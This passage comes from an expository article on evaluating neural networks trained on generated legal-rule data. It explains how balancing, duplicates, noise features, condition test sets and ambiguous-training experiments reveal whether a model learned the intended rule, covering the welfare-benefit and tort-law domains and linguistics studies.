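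But balancing also changes what the score means. On purely random cases, the model that ignores age and distance would score 98.86 percent, less than the model that refuses everyone. Of the claimants it accepted, 81 percent would be ineligible. On a balanced multiple-failure set, fewer than 1 in 200 of the claimants it accepts are ineligible. The model is the same in both cases, and only the mix of claimants has changed. (All these figures are our own arithmetic.)

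In the tort law domain, Steging and colleagues use both the complete dataset and balanced sets sampled from it. The following table shows what a model would score if it ignored one of the five conditions and applied the other four correctly (our own arithmetic):

| Condition ignored | Cases mislabelled, out of 1,024 | Score on the complete dataset | Score on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | 112 | 89.1% | 93.9% |
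| Damage | 112 | 89.1% | 93.9% |
| Unlawfulness | 56 | 94.5% | 96.9% |
| Protective purpose | 42 | 95.9% | 97.7% |
| Imputability | 16 | 98.4% | 99.1% |

A model that ignores a condition predicts a duty to repair where there is none, so all its mistakes are on negative cases. Balancing reduces the share of negative cases from 89 to 50 percent, which raises every score in the table. It would lower the score of a model that wrongly predicts no duty to repair, since each mistake on a positive case lowers the score by 0.45 points in a balanced set and 0.10 points in the complete dataset.

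The table also shows that ignoring equally essential parts of a statute can reduce accuracy by very different amounts. Ignoring causation lowers accuracy seven times as much as ignoring imputability on either dataset, because half of all cases lack causation but only one in eight combinations of the imputability features fails the imputability condition.

Random draws also don't reflect how often different kinds of people claim. For example, they can include five-year-olds, who would rarely claim a pensioner's benefit. Bench-Capon suggests that real data would look more like a single-failure set. People are likely to claim only if they have some chance of qualifying, so unsuccessful claims should fail on one or two conditions, often narrowly. He doesn't regard this as conclusive, because it assumes that claimants roughly understand the conditions. If they don't, real data could hide a missed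 condition just as his first training set did.

A researcher can also balance the training data and keep natural frequencies in the test data. *Narrow Decision Models* does this with 28 types of real legal documents, labeled by an existing classifier. The model agreed with that classifier on 91.2 percent of the test documents, and a simple word-frequency method agreed on 90.2 percent. The difference was much larger for the eleven rarest types, where the average F1 was 0.75 for the model and 0.37 for the simple method. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls both when a method misses documents of a type and when it assigns the type wrongly. With natural frequencies, the overall score barely reflects the rare types, so it helps to report each type separately.

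### Noise features, size and repeated runs

Bench-Capon found that the noise features had little effect on the networks' performance or rationale. However, some will correlate with the label by chance in a finite set, even though the program draws them independently of it. We calculate that in a set of 2,400 cases, two or three of the 52 noise features should have averages that differ by more than 2.4 points between eligible and ineligible claimants. In one of Bench-Capon's analyses, two noise features appeared more important than gender, distance and type of patient, which he attributes to such a spurious correlation.

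A larger set weakens these coincidences. Steging and colleagues used training sets of 50,000 cases as well as 2,400, to make sure that missed conditions were not simply the result of too little data. At that size, we would expect the same two or three noise features to stand out by only about half a point. A multiple-failure set of 50,000 also contains about 29 claimants who fail on age alone and 22 who fail on distance alone, which gives a network more opportunity to learn those conditions. But a larger test set does not make an incomplete rule easier to detect if the mix of cases stays the same. The model that ignores age and distance is still expected to score 99.77 percent, however many cases there are. (These figures are also our own arithmetic.)

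A random number generator produces its sequence from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same cases. Publishing the seed lets others recreate a dataset exactly, and changing it produces new cases of the same kind. Steging and colleagues repeated data generation, training and testing 50 times, and reported the average accuracy and how much it varied. Repeating the process shows whether a result was due to one lucky sample or one lucky network. It does not reveal a fault in the design of the data generator, because all 50 runs share that fault.

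### Wrong labels added on purpose

Real decisions contain mistakes, and benefit decisions reportedly contain many. Some researchers therefore mislabel part of the training data to test whether a method tolerates errors. Možina and colleagues changed the labels of a fixed proportion of the benefit cases and, according to Steging and colleagues, found their rule learner highly robust to these errors.

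Wrong labels are useful in training data but should not be in the test set. If 5 percent of the test labels are wrong, a model that has learned the intended rule perfectly scores 95 percent, and a model can score higher only by reproducing some of the errors.

Wrong labels in the training data can hide a rare part of the rule. In *The MONK's Problems*, Thrun, Bala and colleagues (1991) mislabelled 6 of the 122 training cases in the third robot problem. The part of its rule about green jackets and swords decides the label of only 12 of the 432 robots, so a random training set of 122 would contain three or four of them (our arithmetic). The wrong labels therefore outnumber the examples of this part of the rule, and a learner that treats a few odd cases as errors may treat these as errors too.

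This happened to AQ17-FCLS, one of the programs in the comparison. Its developers had set it to tolerate 10 percent errors, and it learned only the other half of the rule, scoring 97.2 percent. It classified every negative robot correctly but only 94.7 percent of the positive ones, and the 12 robots it misclassified are exactly those that depend on the missing part. Two neural networks also scored 97.2 percent, but their scores alone are not enough to tell whether they misclassified the same robots. Tolerating errors does not always cause this failure, since another program, AQ14-NT, also filtered out suspicious training cases and still learned the complete rule, which surprised its developers.

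### Training cases that return in the test

The chance of generating the same case twice is negligible in the full benefit domain, but duplicates are common in small domains. The test sets for the MONK's problems contain every possible robot, so they include every training case. In the second problem, 64 of the 169 training robots are positive. A lookup table that stores these 64 and answers "negative" for every other robot scores 81.9 percent by our calculation, although it has learned nothing about the rule. ID3, a standard program for learning decision trees, scored 67.9 percent.

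Combining the files makes the problem worse. OpenML, a public repository of datasets, offers a version of the third problem that merges the training and test sets so that users can split the data in other ways. By our count, this file has 554 entries, and 122 robots appear twice, six of them with different labels. A random split will put one copy of many of these robots in the training set and the other in the test set. OpenML also keeps the original split, which avoids the contradictory test labels.

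The tort law experiments have a less visible overlap, because Steging and colleagues draw their training and test sets from the same 1,024 cases. They report that the smaller training sets, with 500 entries each, contain 35.35 percent of all cases, or 362. Half of the 500 entries are positive, and only 112 different positive cases exist. Since 362 is 112 + 250, each small training set apparently contained every positive case and 250 different negative ones.

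If so, the 662 unseen cases are all negative. A lookup table that stores the 112 positive cases and answers "no duty" to everything else would score 100 percent on every test set in the experiment. The researchers conclude from their networks' high accuracy that a small subset of the cases is enough to approximate tort law. I think the overlap weakens that conclusion, because a random third of the cases would include only about 40 of the positive ones. The overlap does not explain the networks' failures, however, since memorising the positive cases would have been enough for a perfect score.

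The usual remedy is to remove duplicates before splitting the data, or to report accuracy on unseen cases separately. Generated texts can share a template without being identical, so removing exact duplicates isn't enough. *Narrow Decision Models* therefore divides the templates, phrases and fictitious organisations between training and testing before generating any text, and allows no paraphrases between the two sets.

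### Regularities that nobody asked for

Every generator produces regularities that are not part of the rule. In a multiple-failure set, eligible claimants fail none of the six conditions, while ineligible ones fail about four and very rarely only one. A model could therefore score 99.6 percent using the wrong rule "eligible if at least five of the six conditions hold". On a single-failure set, where each ineligible claimant fails exactly one condition, the same model would accept everyone and score 50 percent.

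In single-failure sets, no claimant breaks more than one condition. The rival rule "eligible if the number of broken conditions is even" therefore scores 100 percent on them, since zero is even and one is odd. The rule is absurd, because it accepts a claimant who is neither the patient's spouse nor in the country. On a multiple-failure set it scores only 75 percent. (We calculated the scores of both rival rules ourselves.) Few networks will learn exactly this rule, but it shows why a single-failure set should be used alongside a multiple-failure set rather than instead of it.

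Such regularities are harder to notice when the cases have more structure. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) examines logic problems where the task is to determine whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The number of rules in a problem helps to predict the answer, since more rules offer more ways to prove a statement. The paper argues that this is inherent in such problems rather than specific to one dataset, and that there are too many such regularities, including combinations of simpler ones, to identify them all.

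Researchers can still remove some of these regularities. *RobustLR* (2022) gives each training problem similar numbers of true and false statements. The number of rules is then the same for both labels within a problem, so it no longer helps predict the answer. Regularities in the statements themselves can remain.

Random sampling can also leave out whole kinds of cases. Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, studied networks that learn to write a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Networks trained on randomly generated examples did poorly on some other distributions of examples, and did better after the researchers controlled the mix of examples. According to the survey *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning* (2019), such networks can do well on the test set without capturing the full meaning of the programming language, because the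 generator misses important parts of the space of programs. A test set from the same generator misses those parts too.

*Narrow Decision Models* describes a check for shortcuts in the data. The researcher trains a simple classifier on only superficial properties, such as the length of a text, and compares its accuracy with the real labels to its accuracy with shuffled labels. If it does better with the real labels, those properties help predict the label. The researcher also plants a shortcut to confirm that the check would detect one. In a simple version for the benefit data, the researcher would train a classifier on only the 52 noise features, and the classifier should score about 50 percent on new cases. The check finds regularities only in the properties that the researcher included.

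### A checklist before training

All of the following steps need only the written rule and the generated data, so a researcher can complete them before training a model:

1. Apply the written rule to every generated case and confirm the label.
2. Write a small program for each incomplete rule. Six conditions give 64 possible subsets, including the full rule and the empty one. Add any rival rules that seem likely, such as counting conditions or using a slightly wrong threshold.
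3. Run all these programs on the planned test set and record their scores next to the constant-answer baseline.
4. Compare the scores with the variation expected between runs. The accuracy of Steging and colleagues' networks typically varied by about 0.2 points on multiple-failure sets of 2,400 cases, so a rule that scores 99.77 percent is practically indistinguishable from the full rule there.
5. If an incomplete rule scores too close to 100 percent, change the mix of test cases or add a separate test set on which it fails.
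6. Count how many test cases also occur in the training data, and calculate what a lookup table would score.

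## Testing each condition separately

A model that uses 60 as the pensionable age for everyone is wrong only about men aged 60 to 64 who meet the other five conditions. Random test cases rarely include such a man. If a program draws every feature uniformly, the chance that changing the claimant's gender would change the label is

5/101 × 6/32 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.30 × 1/2 = 0.00035,

or about one in 2,900. The first factor is the chance of an age from 60 to 64. The others are the chances of meeting the conditions on contributions, spouse, absence, capital and distance. Half of these claimants are women, whom the model correctly accepts, so it makes about one mistake in 5,700 cases. A random test of 2,000 cases would miss the fault entirely 71 percent of the time. A researcher would need about 17,000 cases for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one mistake (our own arithmetic), and might well dismiss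 a single mistake as an accident.

A condition test set solves this problem because every case in it meets every condition except possibly the one being tested, so the label depends only on that one.

### Building a condition test set

For the welfare benefit, a researcher can build the set as follows:

1. Choose a condition and list its features. For pensionable age, these are age and gender.
2. Combine the permitted values of these features in every possible way. If a numeric feature has too many values, use evenly spaced ones and add extra values around the threshold.
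3. Fill in the other features with random values that satisfy the other five conditions, and give the noise features any values. Repeat this several times for each combination, to check that the model's answer doesn't depend on these other values.
4. Apply the whole written rule to every case, and confirm that the label is positive exactly when the chosen condition holds.
5. Count the labels to find the constant-answer baseline.

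If two conditions share a feature, as in tort law, the researcher also has to leave out the combinations that would violate the other condition.

Bench-Capon built the first such sets for the benefit, varying age from 0 to 100 in steps of five for both men and women. Steging and colleagues also used steps of five. Their age test set has 40,000 cases but only 40 different combinations of age and gender, with 1,000 cases for each. They report that 42.5 percent of the cases are eligible, which fits ages from 5 to 100, where we count 17 eligible combinations out of 40.

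Age steps of five years are too coarse to test the role of gender. Men and women should get different answers only at age 60 in this set, so a model that uses 60 as the threshold for everyone is wrong on one combination in 40 and scores 97.5 percent. The same model would score 50 percent on a small extra set with only the ages 60 to 64 (our own arithmetic).

### The three-step method

Steging and colleagues turned Bench-Capon's check into a general method with three steps:

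1. Measure the model's ordinary accuracy, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. Design condition test sets for selected parts of the rule, using expert knowledge of the domain.
3. Run the model on these sets, and compare both its accuracy and its outputs with what the rule requires.

The researchers let the user decide what accuracy is high enough, and they do not yet give a general method for constructing the test sets.

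The first step should be used only to decide whether a model is worth examining, not to choose among several good models, because the most accurate one may have a worse rationale than the others. In Bench-Capon's experiment, the network with the lowest ordinary accuracy was the only one that used age at all.

This method resembles unit testing, but a unit test can run the part of a program that checks pensionable age by itself. A neural network has no separate part for pensionable age, so the researcher has to run the whole network and keep the other conditions satisfied. A wrong answer then shows which condition the network handles badly, but not where in the network the fault is.

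### A similar requirement for aircraft software

Engineers who test aircraft software also have more possible inputs than they can try. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) warns against drawing conclusions about software quality without testing every input, and says this difficulty is one reason engineers measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the program. The tutorial explains one demanding measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). At the time, developers mainly obtained approval from the US aviation authority by following the document DO-178B, which required MC/DC for level A software, the most safety-critical class.

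A decision in a program is a true-or-false expression made of conditions, such as "off course and not aborted". *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) defines this type of coverage, MC/DC, as requiring tests that show each condition independently and correctly affects the decision's outcome. NASA's software handbook also lists simpler requirements, for example that every condition and decision must take each possible outcome at least once. It recommends MC/DC where running all 2^N combinations of N conditions is impractical.

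The benefit's six conditions can be true or false in 64 combinations, but seven test cases are enough for MC/DC. Since a claimant has to meet all six conditions, changing one of them affects the outcome only if the other five hold. The tests therefore need one claimant who meets every condition and six who each fail a different one. A single-failure set contains many examples of each. A multiple-failure set of 2,400 cases has only about nine claimants who fail a single condition, and we calculate that only about one such set in six would contain all seven cases and satisfy MC/DC.

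Seven cases would still be too few to test a neural network. In an ordinary program, an engineer can read the line that compares age with 60 and use the tests to confirm that this comparison affects the result. A network has no such line, so if it refuses a woman of 20 and accepts a woman of 80, the cut-off could be anywhere in between. A condition test set therefore has to cover the whole range of a feature.

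### Networks trained on multiple-failure sets

Bench-Capon trained three networks on 2,400 cases each, with one, two and three hidden layers. Steging and colleagues used networks of the same shapes and reported the average accuracy over 50 runs. They also trained on 50,000 cases, and on 50,000 cases of the simplified benefit, with only the age and distance conditions. The table shows the range across the three networks, in percent:

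| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Constant-answer baseline* | *50* | *50* | *57.5* | *50* |
| 2,400 (1993) | 98.75–99.25 | 72.25–76.67 | curves only | curves only |
| 2,400 (2021) | 98.87–98.97 | 70.97–72.56 | 50.45–53.19 | 50.03–50.06 |
| 50,000 (2021) | 99.78–99.80 | 80.98–83.49 | 60.22–65.04 | 64.20–66.50 |
| 50,000, simplified benefit | 99.12–99.61 | 98.20–99.20 | 99.68–99.88 | 97.75–98.14 |

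After training on 2,400 cases, the networks in the 2021 experiment scored almost exactly the baseline on distance. They accepted practically everyone in that test set, wherever the claimant lived. On age they scored below the baseline, although they had learned a little about it. The baseline of 57.5 percent comes from refusing everyone, while a network that accepts everyone scores 42.5 percent. If the networks accepted all the eligible claimants, we calculate from their scores that they also refused 14 to 19 percent of those who were too young.

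With 50,000 training cases, twenty times as many as before, the networks' ordinary accuracy rose to about 99.8 percent, close to the expected score of a model that ignores both conditions. The networks did better than such a model would on the condition tests, but on the same assumption they still accepted 61 to 69 percent of the claimants who were too young and 67 to 72 percent of those who failed the distance condition. The extra data made the fault smaller but harder to notice from ordinary accuracy.

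The networks accept too many people rather than too few because the 2,400 training cases include 1,200 eligible claimants but only one or two who fail on age alone. Among the training cases that meet the other five conditions, there are therefore hundreds of eligible people for every ineligible one, and the proportions are the same in the larger set (our arithmetic).

In the simplified benefit, the networks learned both conditions almost perfectly. The small remaining error on distance probably comes from a single misplaced boundary. We infer from the size of the test set that it contains 42 combinations of patient type and distance, so getting one combination wrong lowers accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. The networks with one hidden layer scored 97.75 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.05 percentage points over the 50 runs. This suggests that nearly all of them got the same combination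 wrong, most likely one at exactly 50 miles.

### The four conditions that seemed safe

Bench-Capon concluded that his networks had learned four conditions and missed two. But their single-failure scores were well below the 83.3 percent expected of a model that applies four conditions perfectly, so they must have handled some of those four badly too.

Rijsbosch, in *Responsible AI*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, tested this directly by building a condition test set for each of the six. The networks again trained on 2,400 multiple-failure cases, and the scores are averages over 100 runs:

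| Condition | Baseline (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 50 | 84.5–88.1 |
| Not absent | 50 | 85.2–88.7 |
| Capital | 50 | 78.8–80.7 |
| Contributions | 50 | 76.6–78.4 |
| Pensionable age | 59.65 | 59.2–63.2 |
| Distance | 50 | 50.3–50.5 |

The networks had not fully learned any of the conditions. Even for the spouse condition, which depends on a single true-or-false feature, they accepted about a quarter to a third of the people who were not the patient's spouse but met every other condition. This estimate assumes that the networks made all their mistakes by accepting ineligible claimants. The same assumption predicts 73.6 percent on the single-failure test for the network with one hidden layer, and Rijsbosch measured 74.2 percent, so it seems about right. (We calculated the estimate and the prediction ourselves.)

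The scores also roughly follow the order of difficulty that Bench-Capon expected. The networks learned much of the spouse condition and almost nothing of the distance condition. From the failure rates that Rijsbosch gives, we estimate that the training set contained two or three claimants who failed only on the spouse condition and about as many who failed only on distance, so a shortage of suitable training cases can't fully explain the pattern. The likely reason is that a network can learn about the spouse feature even from claimants who also fail other conditions, because every claimant who is not the patient's spouse is ineligible. A distance of 70 miles doesn't help the network predict eligibility unless it also takes the type of patient into account.

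Rijsbosch then tried several common remedies, still using multiple-failure training sets. All of them improved the single-failure score, but none removed the fault. Adding nodes to the hidden layers raised the score from about 74 to at most 80 percent. Removing all 52 noise features raised it to about 85 percent, so the noise did more harm than Bench-Capon believed. Using far more training data raised it to about 90 percent.

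The thesis repeats the experiment with a simplified version of the Dutch childcare benefit, which has 15 relevant features, 85 noise features and 28,000 training cases. The best network scored 98.6 percent on the ordinary test. It scored about 98 percent on each of two simple true-or-false conditions, but only 69 percent on the condition about hours of care and hourly rate, and 63 percent on the one requiring Dutch nationality or a residence permit. The baseline for all these tests is 50 percent. The problem is therefore not limited to Bench-Capon's six conditions, although the researcher generated the training data for both benefits in the same way.

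### Curves of output against age or distance

An accuracy score cannot distinguish between faults that cause the same number of mistakes. On the age test set of Steging and colleagues, a model that refuses everyone scores 57.5 percent, and so does one that accepts everyone aged 20 or over. A model that uses 55 for everyone scores 92.5 percent, and so does one that has the right age for women but makes men wait until 80. (We calculated all these scores ourselves.)

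Plotting a network's output shows whether it has learned a condition. The output is a number between 0 and 1, and researchers normally count anything above 0.5 as acceptance. To test the age condition, a researcher plots the output against age, with one line for men and one for women, while all the other conditions hold. If the network has learned the condition, the line for women jumps from 0 to 1 at age 60 and the line for men at 65. In a plot against distance, at 50 miles the line for in-patients should drop from 1 to 0 and the line for out-patients should rise from 0 to 1.

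Bench-Capon's curves were quite different. For the networks with one and two hidden layers, the output stayed close to 1 even at very low ages, and gender made no difference. The network with three hidden layers responded to age, but it accepted people who were far too young and set the pensionable ages of men and women 15 years apart instead of five. (Rijsbosch, summarizing these curves, mistakenly reports that the first two networks responded to age and the third did not.) All three networks produced a flat line close to 1 for distance.

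The shape of the curve helps the researcher decide what to investigate next. A flat line means the network doesn't use the feature when the other conditions hold. A sharp step in the wrong place means it uses the feature with the wrong threshold, and two identical lines mean it doesn't use gender.

Steging and colleagues plot the mean output of 50 networks, which can be misleading. If each network's output jumps sharply but at a different age, the mean rises gradually, just as it would if every network's output rose gradually over the same range of ages. Plotting some of the individual networks as well would distinguish the two cases.

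### Tort law and the imputability condition

The tort law domain has only true-or-false features, so there are no curves to plot, but a researcher can list every case that belongs in a condition test set. Each set consists of the 112 positive cases and all the cases that fail only the chosen condition. Steging and colleagues built the sets for unlawfulness and imputability, and we worked out the other three in the same way:

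| Condition | Cases that fail only this condition | Size of test set | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | 112 | 224 | 50% |
| Damage | 112 | 224 | 50% |
| Unlawfulness | 56 | 168 | 66.7% |
| Protective purpose | 42 | 154 | 72.7% |
| Imputability | 16 | 128 | 87.5% |

The networks trained on balanced sets of either 5,000 cases, which covered the whole domain, or 500. These are their scores in percent, again as ranges across the three networks:

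| Test set | Baseline | 5,000 training cases | 500 training cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50 | 99.86–100 | 98.23–99.03 |
| Complete dataset | 89.06 | 99.76–100 | 96.83–98.27 |
| Unlawfulness | 66.67 | 99.67–100 | 92.80–95.71 |
| Imputability | 87.5 | 99.50–100 | 91.22–94.38 |

With 500 training cases, the scores for unlawfulness and imputability are almost equal, but their baselines are very different. Steging and colleagues report that the networks answered every positive case correctly, so all the mistakes must be on negative cases. From this, we calculate that the networks correctly rejected 78 to 87 percent of the cases that fail only on unlawfulness, but just 30 to 55 percent of those that fail only on imputability. The researchers conclude that the networks largely ignored imputability.

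The networks trained on the smaller sets may have remembered the answers to the positive cases, so their perfect results on those cases are weak evidence that they learned the rule. The reported coverage of the domain suggests that these sets contained all 112 positive cases and 250 distinct negative ones.

The networks would have seen far fewer of the negative cases that fail on imputability alone. A training set's 250 negative cases are 27 percent of the 912 in the domain, so we would expect it to include only about 4 of these 16 cases. The accuracy scores imply that the networks got 7 to 11 of the 16 wrong. If they answered the 4 familiar ones correctly, they got roughly 60 to 95 percent of the other 12 wrong, by our arithmetic. So they seem to have learned very little about imputability that they could apply to a new case.

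The network with three hidden layers got about 32 of the 1,024 cases in the complete dataset wrong. Most of these mistakes are of the kinds covered by the two condition test sets, with about 11 cases failing only on imputability and 12 only on unlawfulness. By our own arithmetic, the other 9 or so must involve another condition or several at once. The three remaining test sets would help trace them.

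### Two figures that do not fit

Steging and colleagues also give the average output of the network with three hidden layers, separately for cases where the condition holds and cases where it does not. After training on 500 cases, the average for the 16 cases without imputability is 0.875, when it should be 0. They interpret this to mean that the network gets 87.5 percent of these cases wrong.

This does not quite fit the same network's accuracy of 91.45 percent on the imputability test set. If the network was wrong on 87.5 percent of the 16 cases, it made 14 mistakes and should have scored 89.1 percent. An accuracy of 91.45 percent means about 11 mistakes, or 68 percent of the 16 cases. Outputs between 0 and 1 can't explain the difference. Even if every wrong answer had an output of 1 and every right answer an output just below 0.5, the average output would be only 0.84.

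The figures for unlawfulness do not match either. An average output of 0.018 on the negative cases allows at most about two mistakes, while the accuracy of 92.96 percent implies about 12. (The calculations in this and the previous paragraph are our own.) The outputs and accuracies may come from different runs, or the 87.5 percent figure may be a mix-up, since it is also the share of positive cases in the imputability test set. By either measure, the network wrongly found a duty to repair in most of the cases without imputability, so the main finding stands, but the exact error rate is uncertain.

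### Reporting the results

A single accuracy figure for each test set would hide most of these problems. A better report lists each condition separately and gives the following details, shown here for imputability and the network with three hidden layers:

| | Imputability, 500 training cases |
|---|---|
| Distinct test cases | 128 (112 positive, 16 negative) |
| Probably seen in training | all 112 positive, about 4 negative |
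| Constant-answer baseline | 87.5% |
| Accuracy over 50 runs | 91.45%, standard deviation 3.51 points |
| Positive cases correct | 100% |
| Negative cases correct | about 32%, standard deviation about 28 points |

We calculated the last row from the accuracy, assuming that all the mistakes are on negative cases. The standard deviation of 3.51 points in overall accuracy corresponds to between four and five cases, which is a large share of the 16 cases in the set that can reveal whether a network has learned the condition. Some of the 50 networks must have handled imputability much better than others, so a researcher who trained only one could easily have come to the wrong conclusion.

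The number of distinct cases also matters for the benefit. The age test set has 40,000 cases, but a network's score depends mainly on how it handles 40 combinations of age and gender. Ten times as many cases with the same 40 combinations would not show whether the network's cut-off for women is 56 or 60.

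## Separating the intended rule from a rival that fits the same data

A condition test set can show that a network ignores imputability, but not which rule it follows instead. A researcher who suspects a particular rival rule can test for it more directly by training the model on data where the intended rule and the rival give every case the same label. The model is then tested only on cases that the two rules label differently. If there are only two possible labels, each of the model's answers will match exactly one of the rules.

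### Four cases and four rules

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, illustrate the problem with an invented word. A learner hears that a blue triangle is a "blick", which could mean "triangle" or "blue object". Suppose the learner also hears that a red square is not a blick. If objects can only be blue or red, and triangular or square, there are four possible cases and the learner knows the labels of two. Four rules fit them (the scores are our own arithmetic):

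| Rule for "blick" | Blue triangle (training) | Red square (training) | Red triangle (test) | Blue square (test) | Test score if "triangle" is intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| triangle | yes | no | yes | no | 100% |
| blue | yes | no | no | yes | 0% |
| blue and triangle | yes | no | no | no | 50% |
| blue or triangle | yes | no | yes | yes | 50% |

A test score near zero is as informative here as one near 100 percent, because it means the model consistently followed the rival rule "blue". A score of 50 percent is harder to interpret. It could come from random guessing or from either of the last two rules, so the researcher should report the results for red triangles and blue squares separately.

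Each additional labelled case halves the number of rules that fit, but at least two remain until the last case has a label. In the tort law domain, 362 labelled cases out of 1,024 leave 2^662 possible rules, and 1,023 labelled cases still leave two. Averaged over all possible labellings of the unlabelled cases, any model scores exactly 50 percent on them (our own arithmetic). The labels therefore give no reason to expect one answer over another on a new case. The model's answer on such a case depends on the learner's inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training procedure to arrive at some of the fitting rules rather than others. Researchers also call this a preference, although the network does not weigh alternatives.

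### Two readings of a Dutch statute

The tort law domain has a realistic rival rule, the literal reading of article 6:162, under which grounds of justification excuse even a violation of proper social conduct. The two rules give different results on 42 of the 1,024 cases, all of which have both vun and jus true. A researcher could train a network on the other 982 cases and then see how it labels these 42.

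The researcher would have to watch for two complications. The intended rule labels all 42 cases "duty to repair", because the literal reading only ever removes duties. A network that found a duty everywhere would seem to follow the intended rule, so the researcher also has to check that it rejects the right cases among the 982. Leaving out the 42 cases also tilts the training data. The remaining data contain 214 cases in which vun and jus are both true, and none has a duty to repair. Both rules explain this, since some other condition fails in each case, but a network could easily learn that the two values together mean "no duty". The outcome would then reflect the choice of training cases as well as the network's general tendencies. (We calculated these counts ourselves.)

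### Which verb moves to the front

Most experiments of this kind come from linguistics. To turn "The dogs that don't bark do sleep" into a question, English speakers move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front: "Do the dogs that don't bark sleep?" This rule is hierarchical because it depends on how the clauses fit together. A linear rule that moves the first auxiliary would produce "Don't the dogs that bark do sleep?" For a simple sentence like "The dogs do sleep", both rules give the same question. Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules but all learn the hierarchical one, so they must have an inborn preference for it. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

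McCoy and colleagues tested the argument on neural networks. They generated sentences from a small grammar with 75 words, and the last word of each input indicated whether to copy the sentence or turn it into a question. Sentences with a relative clause, such as "that don't bark", after the subject appeared in training only with the instruction to copy, and the test was to turn them into questions. Because most networks made unrelated mistakes later in the sentence, the researchers scored only the first word of each question. They left out sentences with two identical auxiliaries, for which both rules give the same first word.

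In a related task, networks changed sentences from past to present tense. For "The dog near the cats slept", the hierarchical rule gives "sleeps", which agrees with the subject, while the linear rule gives "sleep", which agrees with the nearest noun. The table shows how often networks followed the hierarchical rule, as the median of 100 networks that differed only in their random starting point:

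| Network | Questions | Present tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 2% | 4% |
| GRU without attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU with attention by position | 78% | 0% |
| SRN with attention by content | 64% | 0% |
| GRU that follows the sentence structure | 99% | 94% |

SRN, GRU and LSTM are types of network that normally read a sentence one word at a time. Attention lets a network look back at all the input words while it writes its output. The network in the last row received the correct grammatical structure of every sentence and combined the words in the order set by that structure.

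If the researchers had tested only questions, they might have concluded that two of the word-by-word networks had a general preference for hierarchical rules. The results on the tense task rule this out, and McCoy and colleagues leave open what preference these networks do have. The networks that followed the linear rule were able to learn the hierarchical one. When the training data included questions for which the two rules give different answers, both the plain GRU and the structured one learned whichever rule the data supported, with 100 percent accuracy on the first word.

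Medians also hide large differences between networks of the same design. The SRNs with content-based attention ranged from 17 to 90 percent on questions, depending only on the random starting point.

The researchers concluded that a human-like preference may require a network with grammatical structure built in. Later work on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, weakens that conclusion. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) starts from evidence that transformers can learn the hierarchical rule from ambiguous data, although nothing in their design favours it. To find out why, the paper compares five training objectives, using models trained from scratch so that earlier language training could not have supplied the preference.

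The design is still in use. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) trains on 100,000 ambiguous examples per task and tests on 10,000 that fit only the hierarchical rule. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) records the probability that a model assigns to the hierarchical choice, which can reveal a weak preference that counting answers would miss.

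### How many examples change the outcome

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how a language model's preference between rival rules changes with pretraining, the general training on ordinary text that comes before a model is adapted to a particular task. They tested versions of the language model RoBERTa on a generated dataset called MSGS, which has 20 ambiguous tasks that each pair one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while every negative sentence has neither. Each test sentence has only one of the two.

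Before running the ambiguous tasks, the researchers checked that each model could learn each feature by itself from unambiguous data. A model that cannot detect "-ing" verbs will go by "the" in any case, so its choice would not show a preference. They also built the test sentences from templates not used in training, so that a model could not succeed by recognising a template.

They measured the result with a correlation that is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature, −1 if it always follows the surface feature, and 0 if it shows no preference. They then replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent of the training sentences with ones that fit only the linguistic rule. With 10,000 training sentences, this means 10, 30 or 100. The more text a model had seen in pretraining, the fewer of these sentences it needed:

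| Words of pretraining text | Disambiguating sentences, out of 10,000, at which the linguistic rule overtook the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | shift still incomplete at 100 |
| 10 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 |
| about 30 billion | shift already under way at 0 |

Models pretrained on less than 100 million words could detect two of the four linguistic features well, and models pretrained on more could detect all four. But up to 1 billion words, they still mostly relied on the surface features when both kinds fitted the data. Learning to detect a feature therefore took far less text than learning to rely on it. The results also varied with the features, so a result for one pair of rules may not hold for another. Most models ignored sentence length even without disambiguating sentences, but strongly favoured relying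 on whether the sentence was in title case.

Disambiguating examples seem to help less when they come from another part of the training. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, trained small language models on text in one language and then on English text from which they had removed the sentences that distinguish hierarchical from linear verb agreement. Some models had seen such sentences in the earlier language and others had not. The researchers then tested how often each model found the correct English sentence more probable than an incorrect one, where guessing would give 50 percent:

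| Earlier language | Without distinguishing sentences | With distinguishing sentences |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The gain was small even when both stages were in English. On a smaller test with natural sentences, German lowered the score by 2.5 points instead of raising it, so the differences between the foreign languages are uncertain. When the researchers used English in both stages but gave the words different internal codes in the second, the transfer failed, apparently because the models had tied the rule partly to particular words. These experiments used the 2019 GPT-2-small design, and far larger models might transfer more.

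### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated pictures of objects with a shape, a colour and a texture. In some training sets, shape and colour predicted the label equally well, for example because every triangle was red and every other shape had its own colour. In others, shape and texture predicted the label equally well. After training, two common types of image network favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture.

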